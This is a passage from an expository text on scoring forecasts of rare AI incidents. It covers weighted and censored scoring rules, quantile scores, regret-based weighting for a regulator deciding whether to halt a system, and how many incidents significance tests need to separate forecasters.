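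A later working paper, *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, extends this censoring idea to other proper rules. The resulting scores focus on a chosen region, and the forecast that is correct within it still scores best on average.

Lerch and colleagues tried all three weighted scores on the simulation in which the extremist, who added 2.5 to every forecast, had scored best on the largest 5% of outcomes. They put all the weight on values above 1.64, where that top 5% begins.

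| Score | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |
| Conditional likelihood | Below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.164 | 0.204 | 2.205 |

The perfect forecaster now comes first and the extremist last on every measure. The scores differ in how far the unconditional forecaster, who gave the same distribution every time, falls behind the perfect one. The unconditional forecaster's threshold-weighted CRPS is only about 6% worse, while its censored likelihood score is 24% worse. With a weight that rises gradually around 1.64 instead of jumping from 0 to 1, the gaps are 17% and 16%, so the advantage of censored likelihood depends on the shape of the weight. A wide percentage gap also doesn't guarantee that a weighted rule will reliably rank the better forecaster first when data are limited.

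Subtracting the conditional score from the censored score leaves −log P for a loss above r and −log(1 − P) otherwise, where P is the forecast probability that the loss exceeds r. This is the logarithmic score for predicting whether the loss will exceed r. In the simulation, it is about 0.164 for the perfect forecaster and 0.202 for the unconditional one. Nearly all of the perfect forecaster's advantage therefore comes from knowing which cases were likely to exceed 1.64, rather than how far they would exceed it.

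### Frequency and severity

The same subtraction works for AI incidents if r is zero. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to an incident and density g(y) to its cost if one occurs. The logarithmic score is

- −log(1 − p) in a quiet year, and
- −log p − log g(y) in a year with an incident that costs y.

The terms in p score the frequency forecast, and −log g(y) scores the severity forecast. An evaluator can add up the two parts separately. The table shows the extra penalty each forecaster should expect over a million system-years, in which about 1,000 incidents occur. The last two columns repeat the split with the threshold at $1 billion.

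| Forecaster | Whether an incident happens | Its cost | Whether the loss exceeds $1 billion | Its cost above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,403 | 0 | 270 | 0 |
| High | 6,738 | 0 | 1,290 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 307 | 162 | 59 |
| Offset | 307 | 307 | 65 | 59 |

Never is missing from the table because its penalty is infinite. The first two columns show that Low and High are wrong about how often incidents happen, Mild is wrong about their cost, and Offset is wrong about both. Offset's two penalties are equal because both of its errors are by a factor of two and the earlier formula for the extra penalty per incident, r − 1 − log r, also applies when the forecast α is r times the true value.

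However, the diagnosis depends on the threshold. With a threshold of $1 billion, most of Mild's penalty appears in the frequency column because Mild predicts too few incidents above $1 billion, even though its forecast of how often incidents happen is exactly right. An evaluator who wants to learn whether a forecaster misjudges the causes of incidents or their consequences should therefore set the threshold at the smallest loss that counts as an incident.

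Years without incidents provide no information about severity, so the cost part depends only on the incidents. A single incident can also favor the worse forecast. Half of all incidents cost less than about $529 million, and Mild scores better than Accurate on each of those, by at most 0.69. Accurate scores better by 3.4 on a $5 billion incident.

The logarithmic score has practical drawbacks here. It needs a density, which a set of simulated losses doesn't supply directly. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone whose distribution excludes the loss that occurs. A forecaster who put the minimum cost at $350 million would receive that penalty if an incident cost $340 million, even though the minimum was off by only $10 million.

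Lerch and colleagues describe a less familiar rule that combines the two families. It replaces the Brier score at each threshold of the CRPS with the logarithmic score:

−∫ w(z) log|F(z) − 1{y > z}| dz.

This score is proper for the same reason as the threshold-weighted CRPS, and it needs no density. It also penalizes errors about rare events heavily. With equal weight on all thresholds, Accurate's expected score in the example is $9.9 million. Low's is 14% higher, Mild's 15%, Offset's 13% and High's 68%. Under the ordinary CRPS, only High's was more than 0.1% higher than Accurate's. A small mistake about the minimum cost no longer changes the score much. Never still gets an infinite penalty after any incident, as does a forecaster who sets a maximum loss that an incident then exceeds.

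### Quantile scores

Some users want a dollar figure for a given level of safety. An insurer might ask how much money would cover the losses in all but 1 year in 10,000. The answer is the 99.99% quantile of the yearly loss, and the quantile score measures how good a forecast of it is. If q is the forecast for level τ, the score is

2(1{y < q} − τ)(q − y).

For a forecast of the 99.99% quantile, each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast adds 9,999 times as much to the penalty as each dollar by which it falls short. The expected penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the true quantile.

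| Forecaster | Forecast of the 99.99% level | Expected quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $1.55 billion | $0.93 million |
| Offset | $0.90 billion | $0.99 million |
| Mild | $0.72 billion | $1.05 million |
| High | $7.18 billion | $1.72 million |
| Low | Zero | $2.00 million |
| Never | Zero | $2.00 million |

(Where a range of figures fits a forecaster's beliefs, the table uses the smallest.)

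High beats Low here because the score penalizes holding too much money less than holding none. Low and Never tie because Low forecasts no loss in 9,999 years out of 10,000, so both hold nothing. The score also doesn't reflect anything beyond the quantile. Taleb complains that value at risk, as banks call such a quantile, doesn't show how large a loss will be once it passes that level.

The choice of quantile levels determines whether the scores can distinguish between forecasters. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths, asked for 23 quantiles from 1% to 99%. All six forecasters of AI incidents would report zero at each of those levels and get identical scores. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to ask for levels above 99.9%.

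The ordinary CRPS is so insensitive because it equals the quantile score integrated over all levels from 0 to 1. Accurate and Never give the same quantiles at every level up to 99.9%, so their scores differ only in the top thousandth of the range. Gneiting and Ranjan also propose weighting the levels instead of the thresholds. If all the weight lies above 99.9%, Accurate's expected score is $1,499 and Never's is $1,999, a gap of 25% of Never's score instead of 0.05%. The expected difference is still $500, though, and the difference in each year is also unchanged. The weighting removes only the part of the score that the two forecasters share, so it can't change which of them scores better.

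### Losses on a logarithmic scale

The CRPS measures errors in dollars, so the largest losses dominate its average. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) suggests taking logarithms of the forecast distribution and the outcome before computing the CRPS. The score then measures relative errors, so a forecast of $2 billion for a $1 billion loss counts about the same as a forecast of $20 million for a $10 million loss.

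Shifted logarithms distort single-number forecasts of the expected loss, but they don't distort forecasts that give a full distribution. The evaluator transforms the forecast and the outcome in the same way, then scores them. This amounts to asking for a forecast of a different quantity, so reporting the true distribution still gives the best expected score. The logarithm has to be applied before scoring, because Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of the CRPS afterwards makes it improper. In their simulation, overconfident models then scored best.

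They tested the idea on seven models that had forecast cases and deaths for the European hub between March 2021 and December 2022. The two scales usually ranked the models similarly for single forecasts, but average scores changed more. Models scored worst on the natural scale when they predicted further growth after an epidemic had peaked, whereas missing the start of a rise, while numbers were still low, hurt their scores more on the logarithmic scale. The hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

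This scale is awkward for rare losses because it gives the severe end less weight. Taking the logarithm of the loss plus a constant a is the same as giving each threshold z a weight of 1/(z + a). Tenfold ranges of losses well above a count equally, so if a is $1, the range from $1 million to $10 million matters as much as the range from $1 billion to $10 billion. A smaller constant also makes the score depend more on whether any loss occurred. Low's extra penalty is about nine times Mild's on the natural scale. On the logarithmic scale, it is about 90 times Mild's if a is $1 million and 290 times if a is $1.

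An evaluator can avoid the constant by scoring frequency separately and using the logarithmic scale only for the cost of an incident, given that one occurs. Like the conditional likelihood score, this score is proper for the forecast of costs. Accurate's expected score per incident is 0.33 and Mild's is 0.39. The logarithm of a Pareto loss has a finite variance, so a single enormous incident no longer dominates the average. An incident that costs slightly less than a forecaster's minimum adds only a small penalty. The score measures whether the forecaster had the right order of magnitude, which is narrower than whether they had the right expected loss.

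## How should the costs of acting and of failing to act enter the score?

A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten does harm only if somebody makes a worse decision because of it. Take a regulator who decides each year whether the AI system in the running example may keep operating. Halting it for a year costs C in lost services and revenue. Letting it run risks a loss L of $1 billion. If the chance of the incident is p, running the system has an expected cost of pL, so halting is cheaper when

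pL > C, which means p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold, c. If halting costs $500,000, the threshold is 1 in 2,000. Accurate and High both forecast a higher probability than that, so a regulator who follows either halts the system and pays $500,000. One who follows Low or Never lets it run and loses $1 million a year on average. If halting costs $5 million, the threshold rises to 1 in 200 and only High's forecast exceeds it. Following High then costs $5 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, while Low and Never lead to the same decision as Accurate.

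*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives a more general formula for cases where acting prevents only part of the loss. The threshold is the cost of acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that cost and the net benefit of acting when needed. If a $500,000 halt would prevent only 80% of the damage, perhaps because copies of the model keep running elsewhere, the threshold rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,600.

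Both formulas assume that the regulator wants the lowest expected cost. A regulator willing to pay extra to avoid a catastrophe would have a lower threshold. The formulas also assume that the regulator can halt any number of systems. A regulator with inspectors for only 50 systems a year would need to know which 50 are the most dangerous. For this situation, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends measures that depend only on how forecasters rank the cases. The four forecasters couldn't help this regulator choose, because each gives every system the same number.

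### Proper scores as averages of regret

Regret is the cost of a decision minus the cost of the decision that someone with perfect foresight would have made. A needless halt has a regret of C. A missed incident has a regret of L − C, because even with perfect foresight the regulator would have paid for the halt. Dividing by L gives

- c if the forecast was above c and no incident happened,
- 1 − c if the forecast was c or lower and an incident happened, and
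- zero otherwise.

Flores and colleagues trace this cost model to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. Regret at a single threshold is a proper score, because a forecaster who reports her belief leads the regulator to the decision she expects to cost less. It isn't strictly proper, since all forecasts on the same side of the threshold get the same score.

In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Schervish showed that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average, or sum, of these regrets:

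score = ∫ (regret at threshold c) × w(c) dc, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

The weight w(c) is never negative, and proper scores differ only in how they distribute it across values of c. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, credit earlier versions of the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971).

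The Brier and logarithmic scores each correspond to a particular weighting of the thresholds. Suppose the forecast is q and no incident happens. The regret is c at every threshold c below q and zero above it. A constant weight of 2 gives ∫ 2c dc from 0 to q, which is q², the Brier penalty for a year without an incident. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc over the same range, which is −log(1 − q), the logarithmic penalty. The same weights also give the corresponding penalties for a year with an incident.

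The Brier score therefore suits a regulator whose cost of halting is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $1 billion. Half of the score's weight falls on halting thresholds above 50%, where the regulator would let the system run even with a 50% chance of disaster.

| Decision thresholds | Share of the Brier score's weight | Logarithmic score's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 2.30 |
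| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 2.31 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 9% | 2.40 |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | 40% | 2.20 |

(The logarithmic score's weights have no finite total, so the table can't show them as shares.)

The logarithmic score gives each tenfold range of small thresholds about the same weight. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%. All four forecasters would tie on accuracy, since none ever forecasts more than 1%. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two conferences, more than half the papers on yes-or-no classification reported accuracy.

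If the true probability is p, a decision on the wrong side of the threshold costs |c − p| more, on average, than the right one. A forecast of q leads to the wrong decision only at thresholds between p and q, so its expected extra penalty is

∫ |c − p| w(c) dc, with the integral running over the thresholds between p and q.

A forecasting error therefore matters only to users whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the truth. Machete found that the logarithmic score penalizes an underestimate of a small probability more than an overestimate of the same size. This is because the underestimate misleads users with lower thresholds, which the score weights more heavily.

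### Choosing the weights

An evaluator who knows roughly what halting would cost can weight only the probability thresholds for action that match that cost. Flores and colleagues average regret over a chosen range of thresholds. Their method moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest end of it, scores the result, and subtracts the score of a perfect forecast treated the same way. This is the safer kind of cap described earlier, and its minimum probability is the lowest threshold at which anyone would act.

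Flores and colleagues tested the method on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent the disease in patients at high risk, but the recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared three ordinary models with one trained to work well around 2%. Over all thresholds, the specialized model had a much worse Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, its Brier score was about 18% better than that of the other models.

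Buja and colleagues offer a smoother way to choose. Their beta family of scoring rules has the weights

w(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. When both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), and increasing α + β concentrates the weight around it. Buja and colleagues designed the family mainly for training models, but it works equally well for judging forecasts.

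Zhu and colleagues treat the weights as describing the people who will use the forecasts. In their example, younger cancer patients might choose surgery if the risk of progression exceeds 10%, while older patients might wait until it exceeds 20%. A narrow set of weights suits a group with similar costs, and a wide one suits a varied group or an evaluator who is unsure of the costs. Costs also vary for AI regulators, since halting a small chatbot costs far less than halting a model that runs a hospital's records.

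For the running example, the next table shows how much more a regulator would lose per year, on average, by following each forecaster instead of Accurate, under several sets of weights. Each set is rescaled to add up to 1.

| Weights on thresholds | Low | Never | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at all thresholds (Brier) | $405 | $500 | $40,500 |
| Equal from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | $40,900 | $40,900 | $4.1 million |
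| Logarithmic, over the same range | $304,000 | $304,000 | $1.5 million |
| Beta family, α = 1 and β = 999 | $277,000 | $368,000 | $367,000 |

High costs 100 times as much as Low under equal weights, but only about 1.3 times as much under the last set, whose average threshold is 1 in 1,000. Low and Never tie in the middle rows because neither would lead to a halt at any threshold in the range.

Better-chosen weights make the score more relevant to the decision, but they have only a limited effect on how well it separates forecasters. The ranking of two constant forecasts reverses at an incident frequency equal to the weighted average of the thresholds between them, so no choice of weights can move that frequency outside the interval between the two forecasts.

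Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, measured how much the weights matter for real forecasts. They used forecasts from a website where members of the public predicted world events, such as changes of leader and new conflicts. They took ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions and ranked them by the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a beta rule with α = 9 and β = 3, which emphasizes thresholds around 75%. The rankings changed with the rule, as the results for four of the ten show.

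| Forecaster's number | Brier rank | Logarithmic rank | Beta rank (α = 9, β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Across all ten forecasters, the correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings was only 0.15. The beta ranking correlated at 0.81 with the Brier ranking and 0.31 with the logarithmic one. Forecaster 1 fell to last place under the logarithmic score because of a few confident mistakes. In artificial data that Merkle and Steyvers published to mimic the original data, two forecasts of zero for events that happened make up about four-fifths of Forecaster 1's total penalty, even when those forecasts are raised to 1 in 10,000. With so few people and questions, chance could explain much of the difference between the rankings.

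A larger comparison covered 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions. Under the Brier score, the average forecast beat 519 of them. Under a beta rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which emphasizes low thresholds, it beat only 333. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that did occur. Averaging forecasts of rare AI incidents carries the same risk, because the average can earn a good Brier score by being right when nothing happens while giving low probabilities to the incidents that do occur.

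Merkle and Steyvers advise first setting α/(α + β) from the relative costs of the two mistakes. The choice of α + β made little difference to their results when that ratio was between 0.2 and 0.8, but it mattered more at more extreme ratios. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 is far outside that range, so an evaluator of AI incident forecasts should try several values of α + β before trusting a ranking.

### Regret at every threshold

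The evaluator can also plot each forecaster's average regret against the threshold before choosing weights. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this plot a Murphy diagram, after a researcher who drew similar ones for weather forecasts in 1977. The area under a forecaster's curve is half the Brier score. The table gives the expected regret at four points on each curve for the running example, in millions of dollars per year.

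| Cost of halting | Threshold | Accurate | Low | Never | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $5 million | 1 in 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| $50 million | 1 in 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Accurate's curve is never above anyone else's. Every proper score is a weighted sum of these regrets, so none can give Accurate a worse expected result than any of the others. Low also does at least as well as Never at every threshold.

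The curves for Low and High cross at 1 in 1,000. A regulator who can halt the system for less than $1 million does at least as well by following High, and one who must pay more does at least as well by following Low. The Brier and logarithmic scores both rank Low first, but a proper score with enough weight on low thresholds, which apply to users whose cost of acting is small relative to the loss, would rank High first.

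Crossings seem to be common in practice. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for Merkle and Steyvers's ten artificial forecasters. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 pairs. Forecaster 3 had the lowest regret over a wide range of thresholds, but forecaster 9 did best between 2% and 4%.

They also compared two sources of recession forecasts for the United States over 186 quarters. A survey of professional forecasters had lower regret at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates, so the survey would score better on those data under every proper scoring rule. The 95% confidence bands excluded a difference of zero only at low thresholds. The survey's advantage is partly due to news from within the quarter, which the model didn't use.

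Murphy diagrams also work for forecasts of a mean, such as an expected loss. The user acts if the forecast exceeds a threshold θ. Whenever θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, the regret is the distance from θ to the outcome. For US inflation over 129 quarters, a survey of professionals did better at low values of θ and a survey of consumers did better at high ones. Ehm and colleagues suggest that the consumers' forecasts better matched a run of high inflation before 1992. The confidence bands for the difference in scores included zero at every θ, so this pattern may be due to chance.

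*Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases beyond a chosen quantile. This would suit an insurer who wants to know how bad the worst years are likely to be.

### Splitting squared error by region

Squared error gives equal weight to every θ, and Taggart uses this to split it into parts. For a cut at the value a, the part that covers decisions above a is the score described earlier for emphasizing high values:

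S₂(x, y) = 1{y ≥ a}(y − a)² − 1{x ≥ a}[(x − a)² + 2(y − x)(x − a)],

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The part below a is S₁ = (x − y)² − S₂. If the forecast and the outcome are both below a, S₂ is zero. If both are above a, S₂ is the whole squared error. Both parts are consistent for the mean, because each is a Bregman function.

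Taggart illustrates the split with 10,000 simulated observations and two forecasting systems. One system's errors have the same spread whatever the outcome. The other's are small when the outcome is below 10 and large when it is above 10.

| Mean score | Uneven errors | Even errors |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The total scores are too close to show which system is better, since the 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from −0.12 to 0.36. But each system is clearly better over one range of thresholds, and the Murphy diagram shows that users should switch from the first system to the second at a threshold of about 8.

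The weights can also change gradually. For daily rainfall in Sydney, Taggart raised the weight from zero at 35.8 mm, which rainfall exceeds about 12 times a year, to its full value at 42.2 mm, which it exceeds about 6 times a year. Even with this emphasis on heavy rain, the better of two Bureau of Meteorology systems depended on which quantile the user needed. One system did better on the 90% quantile one and two days ahead, but worse on the 25% quantile one day ahead.

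For rare AI incidents, the cut has to match the cost of acting, which is far below the size of the incident. With a cut at $1 million, Low's extra penalty of 0.81 is all in the lower part of the score, and High's extra penalty of 81 is all in the upper part. The evaluator can then see that Low is misleading for regulators who could halt the system cheaply, and High for those who couldn't.

### Severity weights fixed in advance

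The regrets above are fractions of the possible loss L, which differs between systems. To add up regret in dollars across systems, the evaluator multiplies each system's score by that system's L. A system that could cause $10 billion of damage then gets 100 times the weight of one that could cause $100 million.

Weighting the penalties keeps the score proper if the evaluator fixes the weights before the outcomes are known and the forecasters can't influence them. Multiplying a forecaster's expected penalty by a positive constant doesn't change which report minimizes it. The weights could be based on how many users a system has or which industry it serves. They shouldn't be based on the forecasters' own estimates of severity, because a forecaster could then understate the severity of incidents for systems on which she expected to score badly.

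Weights based on the damage that occurred make the score improper, as shown earlier. Other weights depend on the outcome less obviously. For example, an evaluator might weight each system by the months it operated during the year, but an incident can end a deployment early. If systems with incidents operate for half the year on average, incidents get half the weight of quiet years, and the forecast with the best expected score for a 1-in-1,000 chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. Weighting by the months of operation planned in January would avoid this.

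Multiplying the penalty by ten whenever an incident happens, on the grounds that missing a disaster is much worse than a false alarm, would count the same cost twice, because the threshold for acting already reflects it. Forecasters who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 would then do best by reporting about 1 in 1,000. A regulator with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would start halting systems at a true chance of about 1 in 10,000, where a halt costs ten times the loss it can be expected to prevent.

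The decision threshold already accounts for the different losses from acting and failing to act. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the regret from a missed incident is 999 times the regret from a false alarm. This weighting doesn't reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk, because halting has the lower expected regret exactly when the chance of an incident is above 1 in 1,000.

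## How many observations are needed to tell two forecasters apart?

A few incidents can put the worse forecaster ahead by luck, whichever score an evaluator uses. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the difference between two forecasters' average scores with the difference that chance alone could produce.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

For each case, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's. If d̄ is the average of these differences, s their standard deviation and n the number of cases, the test statistic is

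t = d̄ / (s/√n).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between an average of n differences and its true value. If the two forecasters are equally good and n is large, t roughly follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Evaluators call a value outside that range significant. If the differences are correlated over time, s must account for the correlation.

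Suppose Accurate is right, and we subtract Accurate's score from Low's, so that a positive t favors Accurate. The expected value of t is then about √n times Accurate's average advantage divided by the standard deviation of the difference. Under squared error that ratio is 0.81/56.9, or 0.01424. For an expected t of 2, we need

n = (2/0.01424)² ≈ 19,700 system-years.

Under the logarithmic score, the ratio is 0.01927 and n is about 10,800. We would expect about 20 incidents in the first case and 11 in the second. Even with that much data, t exceeds 1.96 only about half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result requires nearly twice as much data, about 38,700 system-years in the first case and 21,100 in the second.

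The required number of incidents hardly depends on how rare they are. If the true chance were one in a million and Low said one in ten million, the test would still need about 20 or 11 incidents, but collecting them would take 20 million or 11 million system-years. Coelho proves a general version of this for quantile and interval forecasts, showing that for some pairs, every test needs a number of extreme outcomes that doesn't shrink as those outcomes get rarer.

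Smaller disagreements need more incidents. The table gives the number for an expected t of 2.

| Rival's forecast is too low by | Incidents, squared error | Incidents, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 20 | 11 |
| A factor of 3 | 36 | 26 |
| A factor of 2 | 64 | 52 |

All these figures apply when every incident costs $1 billion. If costs follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the squared-error difference has infinite variance and the formula doesn't apply. Frederiksen and colleagues propose subsampling for such data. The evaluator computes the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and takes the cutoffs from the spread of the results, instead of using ±1.96. This method works in large samples whether or not the variance is finite. But the evaluator still needs data with incidents, because it's impossible to tell from stretches without one how far an incident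 would move the average.

### What goes wrong with few incidents

The normal approximation is weak at 11 or even 20 incidents, because the score difference is so lopsided, with one incident outweighing many quiet years. When each forecaster gives every system the same probability, the statistic after k incidents is close to

t ≈ (k − b)/√k,

where b is the break-even number of incidents, at which the two forecasters' scores are equal. With 10,800 system-years and the logarithmic score, b is 4.2. Accurate needs at least 11 incidents for a significant lead, almost seven above break-even. Low needs one or none, only about three below it. The estimated standard error shrinks along with the number of incidents, so the test looks most certain when it has seen least. With no incidents at all the standard error is zero and t is infinite, in Low's favor. In 1,000 system-years, this would happen 37%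 of the time even if Accurate were right.

If the true frequency were exactly at break-even, the two forecasters would be equally good, and the test should favor each 2.5% of the time. In fact, it would favor Low 7.7% of the time and Accurate 0.4% of the time.

Coelho found the same bias in simulations of 99% prediction intervals. One forecaster gave narrower intervals than the other, but their expected scores were equal. After 250 outcomes, the test significantly favored the narrower intervals in 12% of runs with normally distributed outcomes and 19% with heavy-tailed ones. It never favored the wider intervals in more than 2.8% of runs. In every setting where fewer than 25 outcomes were expected to fall outside the narrower interval, the test wrongly favored the narrower intervals at more than twice the nominal rate. The two sample sizes calculated above for Accurate and Low include 20 and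 11 incidents, both fewer than 25.

### An exact test for Accurate and High

The normal approximation gives absurd answers for Accurate and High. It implies that an expected t of 2 takes about 200 system-years under the Brier score, in which we would expect 0.2 incidents, and about 470 under the logarithmic score, in which we would expect 0.5.

Because both forecasts are constant, we can replace the approximation with the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of each number of incidents if incidents are independent. Accurate and High have the same expected Brier score when the true frequency is 55 incidents per 10,000 system-years. At that frequency, we would expect about seven incidents in 1,310 system-years, and the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%, so seeing two or fewer would be significant evidence for Accurate. If Accurate is right, the chance of seeing so few is 85%.

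The table gives the smallest number of system-years at which the right forecaster has at least an 80% chance of a significant lead, allowing a 2.5% error rate in each direction.

| Who is right | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,310 | 2,240 |
| High | 2,800 | 1,360 |

The logarithmic score needs only about half as much data as the Brier score if High is right, but it needs more if Accurate is right, as the break-even frequencies imply. An evaluator who doesn't know which forecaster is right has to plan for the larger number in each column, which is still lower for the logarithmic score.

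### Whether weighted rules need less data

Lerch and colleagues tested whether putting more weight on severe losses makes it possible to tell two forecasters apart sooner. They used simulations with 10,000 runs each, based on an earlier experiment by Diks and colleagues. The outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. One forecaster predicted that distribution, and the other predicted a heavier-tailed Student t distribution with the same mean and variance. The weighted rules counted only the lower tail. As the threshold moved further out, the researchers increased the sample size so that about five outcomes would still fall beyond it.

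In one-sided tests with extreme thresholds, the ordinary logarithmic score picked the right forecaster much more often than the weighted rules did. The weighted rules appeared to improve as the threshold became more extreme, but the samples were also larger, which helped the logarithmic score too.

When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test with the same false-alarm rate can detect the truth more often than the likelihood ratio test. That test compares the probabilities the two forecasters gave the data, as does the logarithmic score. A Diebold–Mariano test on the logarithmic score therefore comes close to the best possible test, and falls short mainly because it must estimate its cutoff from the data. Ignoring everything outside the tail discards evidence that would help tell the forecasters apart.

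The lemma no longer applies if both forecasters are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues also tested that case, with 100 outcomes per run. They used a normal distribution, a second distribution with the same lower half but a heavier upper tail, and an equal mixture of the two. Under any proper rule, the mixture should score better than whichever of the other two is false.

When the normal distribution was true, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score correctly favored the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more often as the threshold rose. The conditional likelihood score soon stopped distinguishing the two forecasts, because few outcomes passed the threshold. When the heavy-tailed distribution was true, raising the threshold made all three weighted rules favor the mixture less often, until they almost never did. It also made the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored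 likelihood score wrongly favor the normal forecast more often.

Both results occur because, if no outcome passes the threshold, these two scores depend only on how much probability each forecaster gave to outcomes beyond it. The forecaster who gave less ranks first, whether or not that lighter tail is right.

This would happen often with AI incidents. In the version of the running example where costs vary, only 0.6% of incidents cost more than $10 billion. Over 10,000 system-years, there is a 94% chance that no loss passes $10 billion. If none does, a score with all its weight above that level would rank Never first. It would also rank Mild ahead of Accurate, even though Mild understates the probability of such losses by a factor of 164.

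*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends weighting for a narrower purpose, when the evaluator cares only about how well the forecasts describe the tail. The ordinary logarithmic score doesn't easily provide a test of this, because errors elsewhere also affect it. Among rules that use only the tail, censored likelihood gives the most powerful one-sided test. This favors censored likelihood over other weighted rules, but it still needs outcomes in the tail.

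### Wrong winners in financial risk forecasts

Banks have a similar problem with value at risk, the loss that should be exceeded on only a small share of days, such as 1%. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, ran 50,000 simulations in which daily returns followed a heavy-tailed Student t distribution. One forecaster knew that distribution, and the other assumed a normal one. For a $1 million portfolio, the correct 1% value at risk was $26,147, and the second forecaster's estimate was $22,995. Bauer compared their quantile scores with a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level.

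| Days of data | Right winner, 1% level | Wrong winner, 1% level | Right winner, 10% level | Wrong winner, 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 26.0% | Below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 1.4% | 41.5% | Below 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 15.2% | 0.3% | 76.8% | Below 0.1% |

With a year of data at the 1% level, a significant result was about four times as likely to favor the wrong forecaster as the right one. When volatility changed over time, as it does in real markets, the wrong forecaster was significantly favored 10.1% of the time and the right one 0.5%. The forecaster who predicted the smaller loss gets the better score on about 99 days in 100.

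Bauer also considered a bank that understates its risk by reporting a loss exceeded on 2.5% of days as the loss exceeded on 1% of days. The test detected the understatement 5% of the time after one year and 81% of the time after ten. A related procedure, the model confidence set, repeatedly drops the model that looks worst. In simulations with very heavy tails and one year of data at the 1% level, it dropped the true model 22% of the time and the version with normal tails only 2% of the time.

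Bauer recommends evaluation periods of several years but warns that markets may change over that time. He also finds that scoring value at risk together with expected shortfall helps once there are at least two years of data. In the first set of simulations, this raised the share of correct results at the 1% level from 15% to 36% after 2,500 days. After 251 days, however, it raised the share of wrong results from 3.8% to 8.6%. Bauer suggests that better variance estimates might reduce the errors, but leaves that to future work.

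Coelho has since tried two standard small-sample corrections, and neither changed the error rates by more than 1.5 percentage points. Both adjust the variance estimate or its cutoffs, but the errors come from the lopsided differences. A bootstrap-t test worked much better. It resamples the data hundreds of times, recalculates t each time and takes its cutoffs from the results, so the cutoffs can be lopsided too. Its error rate in favor of the narrower intervals was at most 3.6%, except for 6.4% in the setting with only four expected misses. It can't help when the data contain no incidents, because every resample will contain none either.

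Real data show the same bias, though less strongly. Coelho compared six risk models on seven stock indices in 250-day windows, using forecasts for the worst 2.5% of days. Of the significant Diebold–Mariano results, 73% favored the model that predicted smaller losses. About 18% of those contradicted the models' ranking on all the other days, compared with 7% of the results that favored the more cautious model. With a bootstrap-t test, the 73% share fell to 51%.

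### Ways to get more data

An evaluator can collect more observations by counting less severe incidents, counting near misses, covering more systems or waiting longer. Each requires an assumption that the evaluator may not be able to check with the extra data.

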